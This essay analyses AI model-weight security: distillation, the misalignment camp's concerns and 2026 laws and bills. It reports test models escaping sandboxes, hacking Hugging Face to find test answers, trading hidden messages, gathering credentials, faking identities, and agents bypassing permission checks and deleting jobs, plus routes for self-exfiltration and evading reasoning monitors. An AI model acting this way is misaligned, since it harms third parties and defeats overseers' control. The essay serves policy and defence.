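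On the other hand, even a little distilled data can be valuable. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, while developers train large models on trillions, but a modest number of good examples can teach a model to use what it has already learned. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Distillation could therefore have made a real difference, although the companies still needed strong models of their own to start with.

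### Guarding the file while the answers leak

A serious objection to spending heavily on guarding the weights of models on public sale is that a rival can learn so much from their answers. A state has little reason to risk a difficult theft when its companies can buy useful data through a reseller.

Distillation is still a poor substitute for stealing weights. According to AsiaOne, it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time. Officials have an interest in saying so, but the Shanghai researchers also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

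Developers can also respond to distillation while it is happening by closing accounts, limiting requests or hiding the model's reasoning. The three agencies even suggested that companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web observed that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers too and have no way of knowing.

Suppose a rival would be twelve months behind without any leaks, five months behind if it could use distillation, and level if it stole the weights. With distillation, weight security protects five months of lead instead of twelve, so it is less valuable but still useful. By the earlier calculation, security that slowed developers by 10% would then have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 24 percentage points, up from 10, to save as much lead as it loses. Stopping distillation would restore the twelve-month lead and make weight security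 more valuable.

How much a rival would gain from stealing weights also depends on its aims. Lohn thinks China appears to have a different goal from American companies, which are trying to build the most capable systems whatever the cost. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A country that mainly wants cheap models for its factories may get more from distillation than from a stolen model that is expensive to run. It has more reason to steal weights if it wants the best possible hacking tools or a model that can do AI research.

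CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is becoming more dangerous as AI systems begin to speed up their own development. But a developer can keep its best research model for its own staff, which leaves outside companies with no answers to collect. A rival that wanted the model would have to gain access through an insider or steal the weights.

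## Why the misalignment camp wants weights secured

The misalignment camp also worries about the research models that developers keep for their own staff, and only partly because they could be stolen. No developer can yet rule out that it has built a misaligned model, such as one that cheats on its tasks. People in this camp want developers to have time to study such a model before building a stronger one, and to keep it where they can switch it off. Some also want countries to be able to check each other's promises to limit AI. All of these goals become harder to achieve once someone else has a copy of the weights.

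### Time to slow down

In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned training run on hold. Models it was testing had broken into another company's systems in July, and it wanted more evidence about their behaviour and its own safeguards before going on, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A thief who copied OpenAI's existing weights in the meantime could have continued training them without waiting for the results of any checks.

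A pause therefore achieves little if a less careful group can steal the model and keep developing it. Theft is also most dangerous when the developer has paused because it distrusts the model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who might work on the problem, describes how a state or company could steal a model that can improve itself, run it without proper safety measures and lose control of what it creates.

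A thief who takes only the weights might leave behind much of a model's protection. In its investigation, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the kind of test that had gone wrong in July. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the surrounding software and standing instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. Neither is in the weights. A thief could write substitutes but might not bother if in a hurry. A thief can also retrain the model, so it is harder to make a model that stays safe after it is stolen than one that is safe when its developer runs it.

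However, weight security doesn't stop rivals from catching up through their own work. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A developer with perfect security can pause for about as long as its lead lasts, but after that, someone else will have a comparable model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes between one company putting safety before speed and a whole industry doing so, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Secure weights help a single company put safety first, but they can't replace industry-wide action.

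A country with a long lead has more room. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights might preserve the American lead. Washington could then set the pace of frontier development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without needing an agreement with anyone. (Whether it would use the lead to slow down is another matter.)

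### Models that copy themselves

After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model that was mainly responsible, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. This worked because the weights were on OpenAI's own machines. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, encrypting the original would not have affected the copy. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced in response. The bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down, but developers can shut down only the copies they control.

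Self-exfiltration is harder than it may sound, because a running model has no special access to its own weights. It receives and returns text, and it affects other computers only through tools that carry out its instructions. To copy itself, it would have to use those tools much as a dishonest employee would, to reach the machines that hold the weights, read the files and send perhaps terabytes of data out of the building without being stopped. It would then need to pay for or take over chips to run on.

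Paying for computing power could be a real obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of getting the money for one and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require a number. A rack of data-centre chips costs far more than a phone number, but stolen cloud credentials could let a model use chips without paying, and models in the summer's incidents obtained plenty of credentials.

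A cloud company could switch off a copy of an escaped model on its servers if someone told it where to look, and the police could seize a machine running one. Some people in the camp therefore go a little too far when they say an escaped model would be beyond correction. But the model could copy itself again as easily as the first time, so nobody could be sure of having found every copy. Some copies might also end up with people who wanted to keep them running.

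### The incidents of summer 2026

From July to September 2026, the public learned that models from several developers had reached real outside systems during tests. None of these incidents was a theft of weights.

OpenAI's was the most serious. The company was testing several models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for installing software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had meant many of them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they discovered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also gained full control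 of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

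The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Meta confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly to models at other companies (Fortune, 2026). According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google disclosed three cases only after a newspaper asked, and said its model had stopped each time after finding that it had accessed a real company's systems.

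Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of its cases, and AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. OpenAI says its models took credentials, test data and some private data, but it reports no theft of weights.

The incidents are better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. OpenAI's models carried out several steps that self-exfiltration would require. They left a sealed environment, moved through their developer's network and ran code on other people's machines. Covino and colleagues date the escape to around July 9 and say OpenAI did not discover it until July 18 or 19. The models did not take their weights or set up a copy elsewhere.

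As for inclination, the models seem to have been trying to pass a test, which OpenAI (2026) described in its first statement as "a rather narrow testing goal". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

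The misalignment camp can reply that a model might copy itself because a second copy would help finish a task, even if it has no wish to survive. A finding from OpenAI supports this reply. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is closer to what the camp has long predicted than ordinary cheating is.

However, the test conditions were unusual. The models lacked the safeguards in customers' versions, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten were about one in twelve, in a test where internet access was open from the start. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use. But a model has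 to escape with its weights only once, and developers run very many of these tests.

### Defences against thieves and models

Anthropic now lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside weight theft. Much of its security work in spring 2026 addresses both. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. These measures would obstruct a spy with a stolen password and a model with a stolen credential in the same way. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use also helps against both, since an attacker who took over a machine's ordinary software still couldn't read the weights.

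Limits on outgoing data suit models particularly well because a model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. If a group of machines produces 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, it sends out 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending out one terabyte of weights would take about 290 days. A limit slightly above that rate would let the model work normally and still make copying the weights very slow.

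A limit on outgoing data slows the copying of weights, but someone still has to notice it. At one megabyte a second, the limit in the earlier example based on RAND's measure, copying a terabyte takes eleven and a half days. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access on May 26, and OpenAI opened a security incident forty days later, on July 5. OpenAI does not report that the agents reached machines holding weights, so this compares only speeds, but it suggests that such a limit needs much faster detection than OpenAI had.

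Many other defences, such as guards and background checks on staff, are designed to keep people out, so they do nothing to stop a model that is already inside. Developers also give models accounts and real tasks, some of them on the developers' own systems. Anthropic found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of access control and monitoring, and it now uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. A model that writes part of a developer's defences may leave a gap in them, by mistake or deliberately.

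Both companies also use models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes. This probably finds more flaws than human testers would alone. But a misaligned model might not report the flaw that would be most useful to it.

Rules that require two people to approve an action are less reassuring when two copies of one model replace the people, because the copies are likely to share faults. One copy may also persuade the other to approve. One of OpenAI's agents paused over whether to attack an outside company's systems. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it took this as permission.

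Models can also manipulate people, as the fake identities in AISI's test show. Training staff to recognise manipulation therefore helps against models too, even if screening staff for foreign ties does not.

Developers can read much of a model's reasoning, an advantage they don't have against a human thief. OpenAI uses software to scan the notes its models write while working through a problem, but it had not done so in the test that went wrong. It says the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and it improved the software using what it had learned from the incident.

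Such monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its real reasons.

A developer that reaches SL4, the fourth of RAND's security levels, can say which human attackers it expects to stop. It can't say whether it could stop its own model until someone has properly worked out the steps a model could take to copy itself out of a company at SL3 or SL4, which is one of the projects *Securing AI from exfiltration* proposes.

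### Checking an agreement between states

Suppose the United States and China agreed to use their most capable models only for approved purposes. To check what the other's models were doing, each country would need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. If a copy had already leaked, inspectors could report accurately on every declared site and still miss a violation elsewhere.

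Secure weights would also make it easier to let foreigners test a model. The visiting side needs to know that it is testing the model in use, and the owner needs to know that the test won't expose the weights. Special hardware could help with both by running only code that the two sides have approved and hiding sensitive data from both. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

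Some of the same equipment could help both secure weights and limit secret training. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry text but not the data that chips exchange when they train a model together, so the group could answer questions but couldn't efficiently join a large secret training run. It would also slow down anyone trying to remove the weights.

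Weight security would be only one part of such a system, though, because it wouldn't reveal a new model that someone trains in secret. To detect secret training, Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on tracking AI chips from the factory onward, and they worry about training runs spread over many small sites. They also expect physical inspections to stand in for technology that isn't ready, but every inspector or camera near the weights gives spies another possible way to reach them.

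Most of the methods they discuss would take years to develop, and they list securing weights among the work that must start early. That seems right even if a treaty is unlikely, because an agreement can't recover weights that have already been stolen. It can't recover published weights either, and according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders are fully open.

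### Doubts within the camp

Some people who fear misaligned AI think the rest of the camp overrates weight security. They argue that the main danger comes from whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful model, almost certainly one of the largest developers, and that a small group that steals the model later will have fewer chips and always be behind. One objection is that a thief can take the weights on the day training ends. Even then, developers with most of the world's computing power might keep their advantage over a stolen or escaped copy.

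The dissenters also doubt that the large developers will be careful. As an invented example, suppose four large developers each have an independent 30% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 76%, and adding a reckless thief with a 50% chance raises it to 88%. If each developer's chance is only 2%, the thief raises the overall chance from 8% to 54%. Theft adds far more danger when the leading developers are careful, so people who expect them to race regardless have less reason to put weight security first.

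Both sides can find support in the summer's events. OpenAI stopped training, which the most pessimistic dissenters might not have expected, but only after its models had broken into another company. It has since released Astra.

The dissenters' best evidence is that in every one of these incidents, the models reached other people's systems even though their weights never moved. A misaligned model that its developer uses every day could, without escaping, spoil safety research or influence how the developer trains its successor. Securing the weights would not prevent this, though better alignment might. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask developers which of their internal systems would let a model do these things.

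An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training can greatly affect how likely a model is to misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The tests were simulations, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, but the result is a good reason to spend more on finding and fixing such environments.

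The need for alignment research is not much of a reason to spend less on security, since a thief could retrain even a well-aligned model. Alignment and security also need not compete for the same people. When Anthropic stepped up its security work in spring 2026, it moved about 150 engineers from its products to security, reliability and privacy. The researchers it reassigned to safeguards and security came from the teams that train its models.

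## What the three camps have put into law

By December 2026, lawmakers had written weight security into two state laws, a European regulation and the American defence act for 2026, and more bills were before Congress. A law commits its supporters to more than an essay does, so these texts are a good test of how far the camps agree. Most require developers to describe their security or report thefts, but few require them to meet a particular standard, and none specifies a level on RAND's scale.

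### State laws on disclosure

California acted first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored it and Anthropic endorsed it. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a document, called a framework, that explains how it handles catastrophic risks and how it stops people from altering or moving its unreleased weights without permission.

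The company chooses its own measures but must then follow them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A developer therefore breaks the law if it promises to keep weights off staff laptops and then allows them there, but probably not if it publishes a weak plan and follows it.

State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text requires less of developers than the version the legislature first passed, and that the changes followed pressure from the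 technology industry.

New York's amended RAISE Act imposes almost the same duty on model weights as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists this duty as one item among many that a framework must cover. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. But California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

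New York's requirements could also become stricter without another law. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, and the firm thinks it may seek a similar role in AI. If the department's powers extend far enough, it could specify what a good plan for protecting weights contains.

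California's reporting rule does not cover the kind of theft that most worries the national-security camp. A developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that knew a foreign state had copied its model and was quietly using it for research would not have to tell California.

### Europe's duty to protect

The European Union (EU) has gone further, because its AI Act requires developers to protect their models as well as describe how they do it. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover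 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't define "adequate" or specify which attackers the provider should be able to stop. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and find another way to show that they do.

Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and outsiders not working for a state. Whether the company also plans for foreign intelligence services depends on which threats it expects. The code also treats models as possible insiders, and its measures against insider threats include protections against self-exfiltration by models, such as running them in sandboxes. An official European document therefore covered the misalignment camp's main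 security worry a year before OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity. They also worry that the EU leaves providers wide discretion, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that enforcement needs. Both problems apply to weight security, because someone at the Commission has to judge whether a company's security goal is high enough and whether its defences would hold.

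The act's scope may also limit its effect. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it covers providers that place models on the EU market, or whose systems' outputs people use there. It may not cover a research model that an American developer keeps for its own staff, even though a rival state would want that model most.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since 2022 has taken place in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1513 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) requires the secretary of defence to write a security framework for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. Ferraro, a law firm lawyer, calls this "an important first"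 in *CMMC for AI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it lobbied directly for the section and expects it to give suppliers a commercial reason to guard against model theft.

Section 1513 explicitly covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system. Security must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified work. No other American law comes as close to setting a high level of security for weights.

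The Pentagon will determine how demanding this is. The secretary must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Kraus notes that the department's AI strategy puts speed ahead of caution about alignment, but thinks the department and Congress seem to agree on cybersecurity. The secretary had to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The section sets no fine, so a contractor that doesn't comply would face the usual consequences of breaching a government contract.

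A developer could also avoid section 1513 by not selling to the Pentagon. For contractors, the section covers only systems that the Pentagon acquires and their components. That includes the weights of a model the Pentagon uses, even on the developer's own servers, but may not include the weights of an unreleased research model stored alongside them.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill S.4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by making any company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model report security incidents involving any model it develops, not only those it supplies. Incidents include theft of weights by people and attempts by a model to exfiltrate its own weights or break into systems that hold them. Credible evidence of an attempt or a serious vulnerability would be enough to require a report.

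The contractor would have 72 hours to report a theft, an attempted theft, or a foreign adversary's effort to gain access through an insider. It would have seven days to report worrying model behaviour that it had not already disclosed, such as deception or new abilities related to biological weapons. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The bill would put these duties into contracts, and its reporting section includes no fine or minimum standard of protection.

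Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. That committee also writes the Senate's version of the defence bill, so the reporting clause could become law through that bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still settling the defence bill's contents in early December.

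### Guidance from the NSA

The defence act for 2026 also contains a second, much less demanding provision. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by "nation-state adversaries". The agency may work with willing companies and may share the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Developers do not have to follow it. The section doesn't mention weights, but guidance on protecting AI from theft would almost certainly cover them.

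A month before that act became law, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill on the same subject. U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would have the NSA cover procedures for protecting weights, staff vetting, network access control and counter-espionage. The agency would have to interview experts, visit developers' facilities and publish detailed, unclassified best practices. The bill had not passed by February 2026, but section 6601 had by then given the NSA a shorter version of the bill's main task.

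An earlier House version, U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), contains a more radical provision, under which the NSA would identify which levels of security, if any, would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The NSA would also describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expected to become necessary. But a later clause states that the provision on security levels authorises no regulation or enforcement, and the Senate bill omits it.

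Guidance wins support from both parties fairly easily. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed the House version, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. Guidance costs developers nothing unless they choose to act on it, so this support is only weak evidence that the same people would vote for a binding rule.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

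The most ambitious proposal in the House began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk frameworks and hire licensed outside organisations to check them. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the measures that protect model weights.

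The draft drew immediate criticism for reasons other than model weights. Advocacy groups, AI safety advocates and trade unions objected that it would override state AI laws, and Republicans said regulation could harm innovation. Two technology trade groups praised the draft for renewing an unrelated law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that draws on the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

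On weights, the bill starts from California's approach. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to publish and obey a framework covering "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The bill then adds several things that California lacks:

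- A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part about securing weights.
- An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough.
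- Violations could cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation.

The bill lets the official decide whether the minimum requirements turn disclosure into a real standard or only list the headings every framework must have. It also lets the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order restricting a developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order may depend on whether specified security measures are in place, so the secretary could in effect bar a developer from using a model until it secures the weights.

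After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language about containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law since.

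Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a direct duty to protect weights. Large developers would have to maintain a security programme that withstands outsiders and insiders and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe the programme to the public in general terms and to a government agency in detail on request. They would also test their defences regularly and report the kinds of weakness they found. Anthropic also wants outside evaluators with privileged access to protect that access.

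This would bind developers more directly than SB 53 does, but Anthropic does not specify a security level. It lists civil penalties for failing to run required evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. A developer that reported everything honestly but guarded its weights badly might avoid these penalties, although Anthropic suggests other powers against models that pose a significant catastrophic risk.

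### The texts side by side

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | Duty concerning weights | Is a level fixed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers | Publish security practices and follow them | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers | Publish security practices | No, but a regulator can make rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
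| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | In force | Providers of models with systemic risk | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Only "adequate"; signatories of the code set their own goal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Enacted | Pentagon contractors | Follow the Pentagon's framework | Top tier similar to national security systems | Contract remedies |
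| Defence act for 2026, section 6601 | Enacted | NSA | Write guidance against theft | No | None |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Proposed | NSA | Write guidance that covers weights | No | None |
| S.4656 | Proposed | Pentagon suppliers of frontier models | Report thefts and attempts, including a model's own | No | Contract remedies |
| FRONTIER Act, from the Great American AI Act draft | Proposed | Large developers | Publish practices, follow them and pass audits | Left to a regulator | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
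| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Large developers | Maintain and test a security programme | No | Fines scaled to revenue, mainly for other failures |

### What the camps agree on

These texts mostly agree on guidance, disclosure and what the Pentagon should ask of its suppliers. Only two of the enacted texts, Article 55 and section 1513, make protection binding. Article 55 leaves the standard vague. Section 1513 is more specific but applies only to contractors and leaves the details to the Pentagon.

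The fines differ just as much. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3%). Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting 100 days could cost the company $100 million (1%).

Drafters may have left out security levels for reasons other than disagreement among the camps about how much security to require. Attackers and models change faster than statutes, and RAND said that its lists of measures were not a compliance regime. Obernolte and Trahan seem willing to let a regulator set minimum requirements. But a duty to publish a plan is a light burden, so the camps have not yet had to show what they would give up for secure weights.

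These texts are also closer to one widely copied compromise than to four separate decisions. New York amended its law to match California's, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and recommends a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act repeats much of California's language.

### Whose fears are in the wording

Section 6601 is written almost entirely in the national-security camp's terms and treats only foreign states as thieves. Young and Kelly also argued for their bill on national-security grounds, with Young speaking of adversaries racing to steal AI and of preserving America's technological advantage. The bill itself is broader, covering models that match human experts in fields such as biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomy and self-improvement, the abilities that worry the other two camps. It also counts "exploitation of public interfaces" as theft, which could include distillation.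 However, it limits the possible thieves to states and other well-resourced groups, which leaves out a model that steals its own weights.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The harm must involve a model that helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. These criteria reflect the concerns of the misuse and misalignment camps. The definition does not cover a rival state catching up with the United States, although the developer would still have to report the theft that made this possible. The EU's code covers misuse and models that copy themselves, but it does not address keeping a national lead either.

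S.4656 comes closest to combining all three fears. Its list of incidents includes foreign adversaries planting insiders, models trying to take their own weights, and new abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's framework also mentions theft by states, biological weapons and loss of control. Neither text is law, and lawmakers have mostly addressed the fears separately in the texts they have enacted. The defence act covers protection from rival states, while the state laws and the EU code cover protection from catastrophic accidents and misuse.

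If a model broke out of its developer's control, as OpenAI's did in July, but injured no one, the developer's duty to report it would depend on which rules applied. Under S.4656, a Pentagon supplier would have to report it within seven days as unauthorised autonomous action. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report within 72 hours, because it counts any loss of control as an incident, though it does not define the term. California's law and Anthropic's proposal count loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Under either, the developer would not have to report the escape unless the model had also used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

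## How much security to demand and who should pay

Almost everyone in the three camps would agree that developers must protect their weights, but not on how well. Someone who mainly fears criminals can accept SL3 for most models. Someone who fears China wants SL4 or SL5, but also worries that this would slow research. Many in the misalignment camp see slower research as partly a benefit, as long as careless developers slow down too.

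### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report.

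Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because much of SL3 can't be seen from outside. An outside assessor can't easily tell how many programs can read the weights, and could miss defences as well as weaknesses.

Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, according to ai.rud.is's description of the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can stop these attackers yet. Because ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, a company could meet it in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3. Anthropic and its critics therefore disagree about whether it is at SL3 or slightly below, but they agree that it could not stop a determined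 state.

Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from outside providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences.

Anthropic lists ten main controls. For example, it requires a second employee to approve access to weights, allows only approved software on staff devices, and blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. The August report has caveats on six of the ten, but the public version omits the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls. This keeps useful information from attackers, but also from anyone trying to work out which level the company has reached.

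In one incident in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters.

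In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), which companies run to find security holes. Such a break-in falls far short of stealing weights, but three people is a very small team by the standards of RAND's attacker classes.

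OpenAI and Anthropic are both spending more to guard against spies and insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI group. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure staff after they join.

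### What SL5 would involve

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would have to build to reach the top security level. It covers only the measures that take years to arrange. The paper is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

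| Area | What the draft requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
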